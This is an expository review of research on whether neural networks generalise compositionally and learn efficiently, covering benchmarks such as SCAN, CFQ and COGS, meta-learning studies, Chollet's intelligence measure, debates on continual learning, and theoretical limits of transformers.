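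The smaller Llama model turned "bogus" into the Spanish for its opposite by first producing something close to "authentic" in its middle layers and then "auténtico". When it was given a film and had to produce the director's birth year, the logit lens showed no trace of the director, even when the year was right. In 82% of the examples, the intermediate term, such as "authentic" or the director, was either clearly present or almost entirely absent.

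The route depended on how the model's word vectors were arranged. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to any input's vector gives a result close to the answer's vector. The better this worked, the less sign there was of the middle term (r² = 0.65). Accuracy was only weakly related to the route (r² = 0.22). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a function as a single unit if training has given it a good representation of the whole, and otherwise assembles it from parts. Assembly would presumably handle new combinations better, but they did not test that.

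### Structure in the representations

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the structure of a network's internal vectors with its success on new combinations. It tests whether ordinary networks arrive unaided at a scheme for binding words to roles that Smolensky, a co-author, had proposed. The researchers fitted an explicit formula based on this scheme to the vectors of seven language models, then replaced the vectors with the formula's output. The models' behaviour hardly changed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which they studied most closely, accuracy on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

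McCoy and colleagues then edited the vectors. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the success rate averaged 90.3%. This is close to the test proposed earlier for GPT-6 Astra's notes, but applied to a model's internal activity instead of its written text. It is good evidence that the model's operations depend on structure that nobody designed into it. McCoy and colleagues do not call the model a symbol system, because a true symbol system would not fail about one edit in ten. They think networks only approximate such systems.

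McCoy and colleagues themselves point out that structure of this kind does not guarantee success on new combinations. Their example is word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, and if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. A language model could likewise have orderly vectors only for the combinations in its training text. McCoy and colleagues did withhold some pairings, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, and for most tasks their formula still predicted the vectors correctly. However, they withheld the pairings from the formula and not from the language models, whose training text surely included sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

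Uselis and colleagues prove a result about what success requires, for image models whose output goes to simple linear classifiers. Suppose that every concept has two values, and that classifiers trained on any suitable small sample of combinations must be right on all the others and agree in their confidence. Then the vector for an image must be a sum,

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i},$$

with one component for each concept, and changing one concept must move the vector at right angles to the change that any other concept makes. The converse also holds. With ten concepts, 11 well-chosen examples are then enough to classify all 1,024 combinations.

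Real image models only partly match this ideal. In the models that Uselis and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's CLIP, sums of this kind explained between 40% and 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models closer to the ideal were more accurate on combinations that the classifiers had not been trained on. But the image models' pretraining data may well have included those combinations, and a better model could score higher on both measures for some unrelated reason.

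An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, avoided the pretraining problem by training tiny transformers from scratch on robot-style commands. They measured how well the vector for a phrase such as "jump twice" could be predicted from the vectors for its parts. As they added meaningless words to the training commands, the prediction error rose and accuracy on longer, unseen commands fell. A curve relating error to accuracy had an R² of 0.73, although accuracy fell only from about 47% to 42%. Training the network to reduce the prediction error improved accuracy slightly. This improvement is hard to interpret because the target vector in that experiment was the average of the vectors for the parts, which is easy to predict whether or not the network composes meanings. Extra layers made almost no difference.

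### Whether familiarity is enough

Critics object that a model can succeed on familiar cases without being able to generalise. Success on cases like those in training is no evidence about cases far from them, and Zhao's proof still applies to whatever the training left out. Research in computer vision gives the objection some support. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) notes that scale alone has not solved the problem, since accuracy still drops on unseen combinations and depends on how frequent and varied the relevant material was in pretraining. One would expect this pattern if models relied heavily on familiarity.

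Defenders can reply that coverage may be enough in practice. An employer cares about errors on the tasks that come up, and has no reason to mind if a model handles those tasks because it trained on something similar. Coverage can also be enough when it is far from exhaustive. The training set in Wang and colleagues' main chaining experiment held only about 38% of the chains that its facts allowed, and the network learned to complete the rest. It needed each fact to have appeared as the second step of some training chain. The number of parts and roles grows far more slowly than the number of combinations, and theorems about coverage give conditions under which a limited set of combinations is enough. Familiarity in any simple sense also can't explain the proofs of long-open problems that AI systems found in 2026, although many of the techniques in those proofs were probably familiar.

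The reply is convincing for work that changes slowly and leaves plenty of records. It is weaker for facts that arrive after training, such as a company's new price list or last week's court ruling. If a developer then trains the model on these facts only as isolated statements, the facts are in the same position as Wang's 5%. Putting them in the prompt avoids this problem, as long as someone knows which facts the task will need.

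Sutton thinks coverage can never be complete. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, a former student of his, defend the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, a network will always be missing something, and it matters a great deal how much data and computation the network needs to learn what is missing.

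## The view that the gap is in how efficiently networks learn

A network that learns a general rule may need a million examples to do so, where a person would need ten. Researchers who think this is the gap that matters expect networks to struggle mainly on tasks where examples are scarce or expensive, which include a lot of ordinary work.

### Skill per unit of information

Chollet gave this view its formal version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it, either by writing the knowledge into the program or by training on unlimited data. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns information into skill. Each task contributes, on average over the ways the training might go,

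$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

and the system's intelligence is the mean over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 100 bits long. Priors are the fraction of those bits that the learner has before it starts. Each round of practice offers some relevant information that the learner still lacks, and experience is the total of this information over all rounds, divided by 100 bits. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program that would still be missing given only the learner's starting state and the shortest program that gets every practice example right.

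Suppose two learners both start with 20 of the 100 bits, practise on the same examples and reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5. The fast one absorbs the other 80 bits in a single round. Its priors and experience add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so it scores 0.5 times its skill. The slow one absorbs 20 bits a round, so its four rounds present 80, 60, 40 and 20 bits that it lacks. These total 200 bits, so its experience is 2 and it scores 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23, times its skill. Both would get the same exam result, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is more than twice as intelligent. A program whose developer had typed in the whole solution would also pass the exam, but it would score zero on Chollet's measure because it would have nothing left to generalise.

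The measure fits badly with the hope that training will succeed by finding the simplest rule. Chollet gives an example with two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", which fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If −0.1 turns out to be false, the short rule is right and the longer program is wrong. Chollet argues that to be ready for surprises, a system must keep information it didn't need to fit past data.

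Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests such as his ARC-AGI puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this kind of efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Aguilera Briones warns that a test built on the definition could measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet says that other definitions may be equally valid.

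### Sutskever's argument

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was puzzled that models with excellent test scores could still introduce a second bug when asked to fix a first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

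Part of Sutskever's explanation is that companies, perhaps unintentionally, choose their reinforcement learning tasks with the public tests in mind. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

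Sutskever also considers whether evolution explains the human advantage. It might for vision and movement, because our ancestors depended on them for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are far too recent, and people learn those well too, so he concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period". This inference is weaker than it sounds, because new skills can draw on abilities that evolved earlier. For example, Chollet's list of innate human knowledge includes small numbers and basic geometry.

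Sutskever's best guess is that people rely partly on a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until a program grades its answer. A teenager learning to drive senses mistakes immediately, which may be why ten hours of practice can be enough. But Sutskever thinks a value function only speeds up learning, and that the deeper cause is a principle he declined to discuss in public. He takes people as proof that the principle exists, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported in August that SSI had raised $7 billion and might soon show a product.

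### Measuring the gap

A 2024 study shows the inefficiency in a small, controlled case. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million weights from scratch on puzzles that interleave two lists of made-up words. The network had to follow a trail through one list, where the last two letters of each word match the first two of the next, and write down the neighbour of every word on the trail. It was also trained on the parts separately: copying a list, copying it backwards and following the trail.

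The network mastered all the parts but then needed about a million examples to learn the combined task, roughly ten times as many as all the parts together. Practising the parts gave no significant benefit. A simple search program that received the parts as ready-made operations learned the combined task from one example. Three other tasks, including multiplication of long numbers, also took more examples than their parts combined.

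Thomm and colleagues add that the million examples contain about six times as many tokens as the words a 13-year-old has heard. That comparison exaggerates the child's advantage, because each token in the experiment was a single character. A network trained from scratch also starts with no examples of combining things, whereas a pretrained model's training data contains many examples of people doing so. GPT-4 and Gemini did fail on the same tasks when given a few examples in the prompt, but those models are long out of date.

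Patel estimated the gap for current systems in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour has met about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many and may be more than 500,000 times. Counting everything a child sees and hears raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions, but Patel doubts that the extra data matters much. People blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, and those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

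Larger networks learn more from each example, so one might hope that size will close the gap. Patel checked this against the scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a language model's loss from its number of weights N and of training tokens D:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Adding weights shrinks only the first fraction. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between N and D, the first fraction is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the second. An infinitely large network would eliminate the first fraction, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 at the same loss. This would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far less than 50,000.

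A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that loss is a strange measure, since people would do far worse than models at predicting the next token. Another pointed out that a model with slightly lower loss might learn new tasks much faster. Both objections seem right. The calculation puts a limit on how much size can help pretraining, but we can infer little from it about how quickly the trained model learns.

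### Whether pretraining corresponds to evolution

A common reply is that comparing a child with a network that starts from random weights is unfair, because evolution has already pretrained the child. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store a trained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (at two bits per letter it is under one), while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have stored a good way of training a brain in that space.

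Under Chollet's measure, this distinction determines whether comparing people with networks is fair. Innate knowledge counts as a prior and lowers the learner's score, but innate ways of learning do not, because Chollet regards them as intelligence itself. If evolution mostly gave people a better learning algorithm, the comparison is fair and networks score lower.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much data a piece of innate knowledge saves. "Objects continue to exist when out of sight" is a short sentence, but a learner without that knowledge would need a lot of observation to work it out. Sharing weights between digits takes a line or two of code, and it let Marcus's network copy a digit it would otherwise have got wrong. So even a small genome could encode knowledge that greatly reduces the data a learner needs.

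Patel's other answer is harder to rebut. Even after pretraining, a model needs an enormous amount of practice to learn each new skill. He describes companies hiring hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for jobs as narrow as polishing Word documents. The model then, he says, attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Evolution cannot explain this difference, because the model has already had its pretraining.

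According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI researcher Karpathy agreed with Patel that DNA contains learning algorithms, but saw no need to copy them. In his view, engineers want useful systems, and they know how to build "ghosts" rather than animals.

### Learning within a session

Defenders of current methods also reply that training efficiency matters little. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what counts is how fast the model learns in context. A model that was slow to train can still learn new tasks quickly. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) described networks that, after long training on many related tasks, learned new ones from few examples, though only within their own domain.

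Chollet's formula supports this reply. Priors include only information relevant to the task, so training on trillions of tokens about other things barely lowers the model's score. If a pretrained model works out a truly unfamiliar game from a few dozen moves, both terms in the denominator are small and the model scores well.

The dispute is then about how far such quick learning extends. Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (late June 2026), calls this an open empirical question. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short inputs may perform worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The best evidence on the other side came in September, when GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3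 games as it played them. But those games are much smaller than a job, where new employees often take six months to become useful.

### Keeping what was learned

A model loses what it learns in context when the session ends. Continual learning means changing the weights with experience after release, and Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called its absence a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, and concluded that large firms were slow to adopt the models because it was hard to get humanlike work out of them. Sutskever agrees that learning on the job is important. He pictures a future superintelligence as a gifted 15-year-old who knows little and learns by working as a programmer or a doctor.

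The obvious substitute is for a model to write down what it learned and read the notes next time. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played. The comparison is fair for skills that people cannot put into words. But much of what a new employee learns is facts and procedures, such as who approves an invoice, and notes work well for those. Astra's notes on its games show that a model can also record rules it has worked out for itself.

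Keeping the whole session takes a lot of memory. A transformer stores numbers for every token in its input and uses them to process later tokens. Patel estimates that Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores 320 kilobytes per input token, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits of weights it has per token of training text. A million tokens of experience would fill 320 gigabytes. Patel also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps people generalise, because it forces them to drop the details.

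Writing to the weights brings back the inefficiency of training. Cursor, a coding tool, has a feature that learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day, far more than a single office produces. One proposed remedy, on-policy self-distillation, uses the model with a long session still in its input as the teacher, and the same model without that session as the student. The student attempts a task, and training shifts its weights so that its probability for each token moves closer to the teacher's. This gives a signal at every token and needs no program to check the answer. It also trains the student to use information from the session, which might avoid the failure that Wang and colleagues found with facts stored only as isolated statements, though that is a guess.

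A more speculative remedy is for the model to build simulations of its work and practise in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, plays dozens of imagined games for every real step, so it would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

New training can also overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, calls it "totally curable" with ideas from his own group's training method. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports optimism at Anthropic too, where Amodei thought continual learning might be easier than it seems and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel was more cautious. In a December 2025 essay, quoted by readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected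 partial versions within a year and human-level continual learning perhaps 5 to 10 years later. By June 2026 he was sketching how an early form might work at the end of 2027. A model would work beside someone for a week and, if the person approved, absorb the week's lessons into its weights.

### Where inefficiency matters

Developers can afford wasteful training for common tasks, and Patel concedes that their revenue shows how valuable those tasks are. Still, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it odd to expect humanlike learners soon while paying to train models to use web browsers and Excel, which such a learner would pick up at work. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, replied to the 2026 essay that companies would do better to build on their models' strengths than to chase human-style learning, whose arrival nobody can predict.

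Learning is harder for tasks that a model cannot practise repeatedly. Patel notes that models improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, although a program can check the results of both. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of some code, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. Copies of popular websites may solve that problem. Lawsuits, elections and new businesses cannot be copied this way, so a model would have to learn from the few real cases, whose results can take years to arrive.

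## Controlled tests with artificial languages

Experimenters who use an artificial language write its grammar and generate every sentence, so they know which test sentences are new to the network. Since 2017, researchers have used such languages to test whether networks learn rules or only patterns that resemble them.

### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a language of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and must output the matching actions, which here are a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the usual design for machine translation before transformers.

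When the commands were split at random, the best network translated 99.8% of the held-out ones correctly. Training on only 4% of the commands was enough to reach about 93% accuracy. But when networks were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In the best-known test, which has the same design as the toy robot example, "jump" appeared in training only as a command by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

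The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so the network had been trained to produce that action in many contexts, but it had been trained to produce a jump only for the bare command. This difference showed in its internal vectors, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction. The nearest training command to "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73, while the nearest to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so its training on "run twice" did not help with "jump twice".

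Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with 8 added and 88.4% with 32. This fits the efficiency view at least as well as the view that networks lack rules, since the network learned to use the word but needed dozens of examples. However, some errors are hard to explain if the network had learned a rule. In the "turn left" test, a network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

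*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to Hupkes and colleagues, SCAN's creators also criticised their own first tests and devised new ones that only rearrange well-practised words. They found more signs of systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally.

### CFQ and COGS

Holding back one word creates only one kind of new combination. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, had an algorithm choose the split instead. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, many of them about films, and the network must translate each into a database query. The program that generated the questions recorded which grammar rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call single rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. The algorithm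 sorts questions into training and test sets so that atoms are about equally common in both while compounds differ as much as possible. It measures the difference by

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where p_k is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test set. D is 0 when all the shares match and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common.

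For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights the training and test sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the sum depends mainly on whether a compound occurred in training at all. A compound that makes up half of the test set but only 1% of the training set still adds 0.34 to the sum, compared with 0.5 if it were equally common in both and 0 if it were missing from training.

In the hardest splits, divergence was 0.02 for atoms and about 0.7 for compounds. A transformer trained on about 96,000 questions scored 98.5% on a random split but 17.9% on these. Two other networks did about the same. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the relationship also held for networks designed to generalise to new combinations. The most common error was to drop part of the question,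 such as one verb from "executive produced and edited".

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. A network learns to translate sentences into logical formulas from 24,155 examples, and is then tested on 21 kinds of novelty. In most of them, a familiar word takes a new role. "Hedgehog", for example, occurs in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Three of the 21 involve new structures, such as clauses or phrases nested 3 to 12 deep when training sentences nest them at most two deep.

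A transformer and two recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16% to 35% on the novel kinds, with the transformer scoring highest. Nearly all the successes on the novel kinds involved using words in new roles, a task that *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes as filling fixed templates. Accuracy on new structures was close to zero. The networks failed even on sentences with three to five levels of nesting, which people can understand. A transformer five times larger did no better. Training on 100 examples of each critical word instead of one raised the scores, but this remedy applies only to words.

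Part of the failure on COGS had little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of COGS's formula notation greatly affected performance, and argued that this casts doubt on the benchmark's validity.

### Changes to the training recipe

Training methods also mattered. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised the transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% without a new design. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, a common practice that ends training once the loss on familiar kinds of sentence stops improving. Removing early stopping alone raised the score to 65%. As in grokking, the network had mastered the familiar cases long before it finished improving on the new ones. Most of the remaining gain came from changes to the learning rate and to the scaling of the vectors that represent words and their positions. In the original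 set-up, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced the score to 2.5%.

Another change helped transformers generalise to longer outputs. A transformer given each word's absolute position tends to learn where training outputs ended and stop there. Csordás and colleagues instead gave the network the distances between words and shared weights across its layers. It scored 100% on longer SCAN commands when training included outputs of up to 26 actions, but only 20% with Lake and Baroni's original limit of 22. At that limit, 80% of the test commands also need combinations that never occur in training, so most of them test more than length.

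On the hardest CFQ splits, the same methods raised the average score only from 19% to 20%. So some of the best-known failures were largely due to how the networks were trained, while others persisted even with much better training. Researchers could not have told the two kinds apart using the ordinary tests, because nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on them.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

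Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported success with a standard transformer after changing what it was trained on. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains the network on a long series of episodes, each with its own miniature language.

In one episode, "dax" might mean RED, "wif" might mean BLUE, and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous word three times". The network receives 14 examples, such as "dax fep" with the answer RED RED RED, and must then translate new phrases such as "wif fep". All the word meanings and the rules change in the next episode, so the network can succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples. Training covers 100,000 such episodes. The weights stay fixed during the test, so any learning happens in context.

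Lake and Baroni gave people similar tasks and compared their answers with the network's. People made characteristic mistakes, such as translating word for word and ignoring a rule, so Lake and Baroni trained one version of the network on episodes in which about a fifth of the target answers imitated such mistakes. They concluded that networks can reach "human-like systematicity when optimized for their compositional skills", and that this successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But they expected the method to work only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and it failed on SCAN's longer commands.

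### The Darmstadt study

Willkomm and colleagues re-examined MLC and distinguished three levels of evidence that a network has learned to compose. The weakest is a high score on a benchmark whose test episodes come from the same source as the training episodes. Behavioural evidence is stronger, and requires the network to keep applying a rule when the experimenter changes the length or structure of the query in a controlled way. The strongest would be to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and show that it predicts the network's answers, which they did not attempt.

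Their own copy of the transformer scored 95.2% on new queries in the benchmark, but few of these test new structure. Of the 200 test grammars, 178 use a set of rule types that also occurred together in training, and only one contains a rule type absent from training. Most queries are short, and about three-quarters of those in training apply at most one rule. The transformer scored 74.0% on the hardest type of query, in which the outermost rule joins two phrases of any length.

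Accuracy fell as inputs grew, even within the range of lengths used in training, from 98.4% at two tokens to 64.5% at eight, the longest in training. It dropped to 16.3% at nine tokens and was below 1% from ten onwards. The network could still reproduce at least 99% of the examples it had been given at the trained lengths, so it had not simply lost access to them. Accuracy also declined when the grammar and examples stayed the same and only the query grew. Adding more examples could also lower accuracy. A network trained with 15 examples per episode scored 88% when the test episodes had 25 and 41% when they had 40.

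Other tests changed the rules. In these languages, the left half of a rule has a form such as "word, instruction, word", and the right half has a form such as an order of repetition. When Willkomm and colleagues paired familiar halves that had never occurred together, the transformer scored 95%, about the same as on familiar pairings. When they changed a property that had been constant throughout training, such as the position of the instruction, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%, although the prompt demonstrated the new rule just as often. In another test, they gave a word a two-colour meaning, which no word had in training, and showed the word only inside longer phrases. When the network was tested on the word alone, it always produced a single colour.

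The most informative failure involved two rules that the network could apply separately. Rule f reverses the order of its two parts, and rule g keeps it. The examples in the prompt demonstrated both rules and both ways of combining them in pairs. The transformer correctly answered every query that used f three times, but none that used f, then g, then f (f-g-f) and 2.6% of those that used g, then f, then g (g-f-g). Willkomm and colleagues also posed each of these queries in two pieces: the inner expression, and the outer step with the correct inner result filled in. The network got both pieces right in 98.8% of cases for f-g-f and in all cases for g-f-g. Most of its wrong answers to f-g-f queries matched the result of using f throughout.

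This is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said an associative system might have. Lake and Baroni's proviso does not cover it, because the lengths and rule types were all within the training range. One of Lake and Baroni's own released networks failed in the same way, so the problem is not specific to the copy. The result is weaker evidence against the claim that MLC is human-like, because nobody has tested people on these chains. Willkomm and colleagues also trained each of their networks only once.

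### Size and variety

More capacity alone would probably not have fixed these errors. When Willkomm and colleagues widened the transformer from 32 to 128 units, its benchmark score rose from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width to 256 units added only about two percentage points.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug are more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They report that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of known task components as data and network size grew, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the space of possible tasks. Both studies could be right, because MLC's training episodes cover a narrow range of structures and rarely include long chains of rules. Willkomm and colleagues did not test a wider range. They accept that wider training may extend the structures on which such networks succeed, but leave open whether the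 chaining failure would stay where it is or merely move.

Two other experiments give some support to the idea that variety and size matter. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a simulated learner on a third of the possible commands and tested it on the rest. The learner succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, and on 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The larger vocabulary also meant more training commands, 60 instead of 16, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

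Qi and colleagues tested transformers of different sizes on digit-board puzzles. Among the puzzles whose moves interact, the smallest model, with about 1 million weights, solved 0.3% of the third with the longest solutions, and the largest solved 15.8%. When the researchers supplied every move except the last, accuracy returned to roughly the level of an ordinary test. This suggests that SCAN and similar tests leave out much of the difficulty in real problems, which is finding a plan. A SCAN command already spells out what to do and in what order.

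### Tests on large language models

Early results on pretrained models did not suggest that size would solve the problem. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of tasks similar to COGS. After fine-tuning on each task, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When the models instead learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but they still trailed smaller fine-tuned models.

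Repeating the old benchmarks on today's models would provide little evidence about compositional generalisation, because similar sentences have probably appeared in the pretraining text. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) therefore asked models about the meanings of short phrases. For example, a small elephant is an elephant and an animal but not a small animal, and a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not.

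On the coat questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored 77% with 2 billion weights and 45% with 9 billion. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity still found information about the right answers in every model, though this doesn't show that the models use it. The elephant results are also hard to interpret, because five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gave the same answer to a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would get that score under this scoring method, so these results may reflect the prompts more than the models' ability to compose. All the models were small and are now old.

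The rule-generation method of Xu and colleagues avoids the leakage problem by not holding out any examples. A hidden rule turns a string of four letters into a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells of the grid. The model sees all 16 possible strings with their grids and must write a program that describes the rule.

Xu and colleagues then measure how far the program compresses the data. A program that has found the structure needs 8 entries, one for each value of each letter. Each entry links 1 letter to 4 cells, so its size is 5 and the total is 40. A program that just lists the 16 cases needs 16 entries of size 20, or 320 in total. Each wrong grid adds 20 to the size L, and the score is

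$$C = 100 \times \frac{320 - L}{320 - 40},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 100.

When each letter controlled one row, in order, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.9. When each letter controlled four random cells, they scored 0.7 and 10.0, and no other model scored higher. The structure is equally simple in both versions, so a learner that looked for independent parts should have found it in either. Lack of programming skill doesn't explain the low scores, because the four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when given a description of the random rule in words.

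However, o3-mini made almost no errors on the random version. Its score was low because it mostly listed the cases, and a low score doesn't show whether a model failed to see a pattern or simply stopped at a correct table. Xu and colleagues also ran a more conventional test, in which models saw 8 of the 16 cases and had to produce grids for unseen strings. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest model they tried, was right every time with ordered rows and 30% of the time with random cells. This result is better evidence of a real weakness, but it is weak evidence about current frontier models, which are much more capable. GPT-6 Astra's success in working out the rules of unfamiliar games suggests that it would do considerably better.

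### What small networks can show about large ones

The best-controlled experiments use the networks least like frontier models. Researchers can be sure that a combination is new to a network only if they control its training data, and so far they have mostly done this with networks that have a few million weights and are trained only on the test language.

The same transformer design scored 2.5% or 81% on COGS depending on how it was trained, so no single score from these tests is good evidence of a limit on frontier models. The tests also do not let a network write out intermediate steps. If a network in the Darmstadt study could have recorded the inner result before taking the outer step, it would have faced only questions that the transformer answered almost perfectly, although it would also have had to work out which step came first.

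Frontier models are also transformers trained by gradient descent, and the experiments on small networks show that training a transformer this way does not guarantee that it learns a general rule, even if it scores very well on fresh examples and answers every part of a problem correctly. If a developer tests each skill separately and reports a high average, the combinations of skills remain untested, whatever the size of the network. Only tests on the larger models can establish how often they fail on those combinations.

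The Darmstadt tests would be easy to adapt for that purpose. An episode needs only 14 short examples and a query, which fit in a prompt, and the experimenter can invent new words and rules for each one. Pretraining might still have made the general style of puzzle familiar, but the training data could not have included the answers.

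## What theorems say about combining steps and handling longer inputs

A network that fails on a new combination may be unable to represent the right rule under any setting of its weights. It may be able to represent the rule, but training may produce a different one. Or the training examples may fit several rules, so that no learner could determine from them which is right. Experiments on artificial languages often cannot distinguish these causes. Mathematicians have proved results about each separately, mostly for simplified versions of real networks.

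### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in parallel, and the number of layers is the same for a ten-word prompt as for a ten-thousand-word one. A transformer that answers immediately therefore does a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the problem is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, which count the ones among their inputs and compare the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that accepts at most three ones rejects 110011.

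TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers in their model can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed the numbers inside the network have about log n bits, enough to point to any position in the input but too few to store the whole input in one vector.

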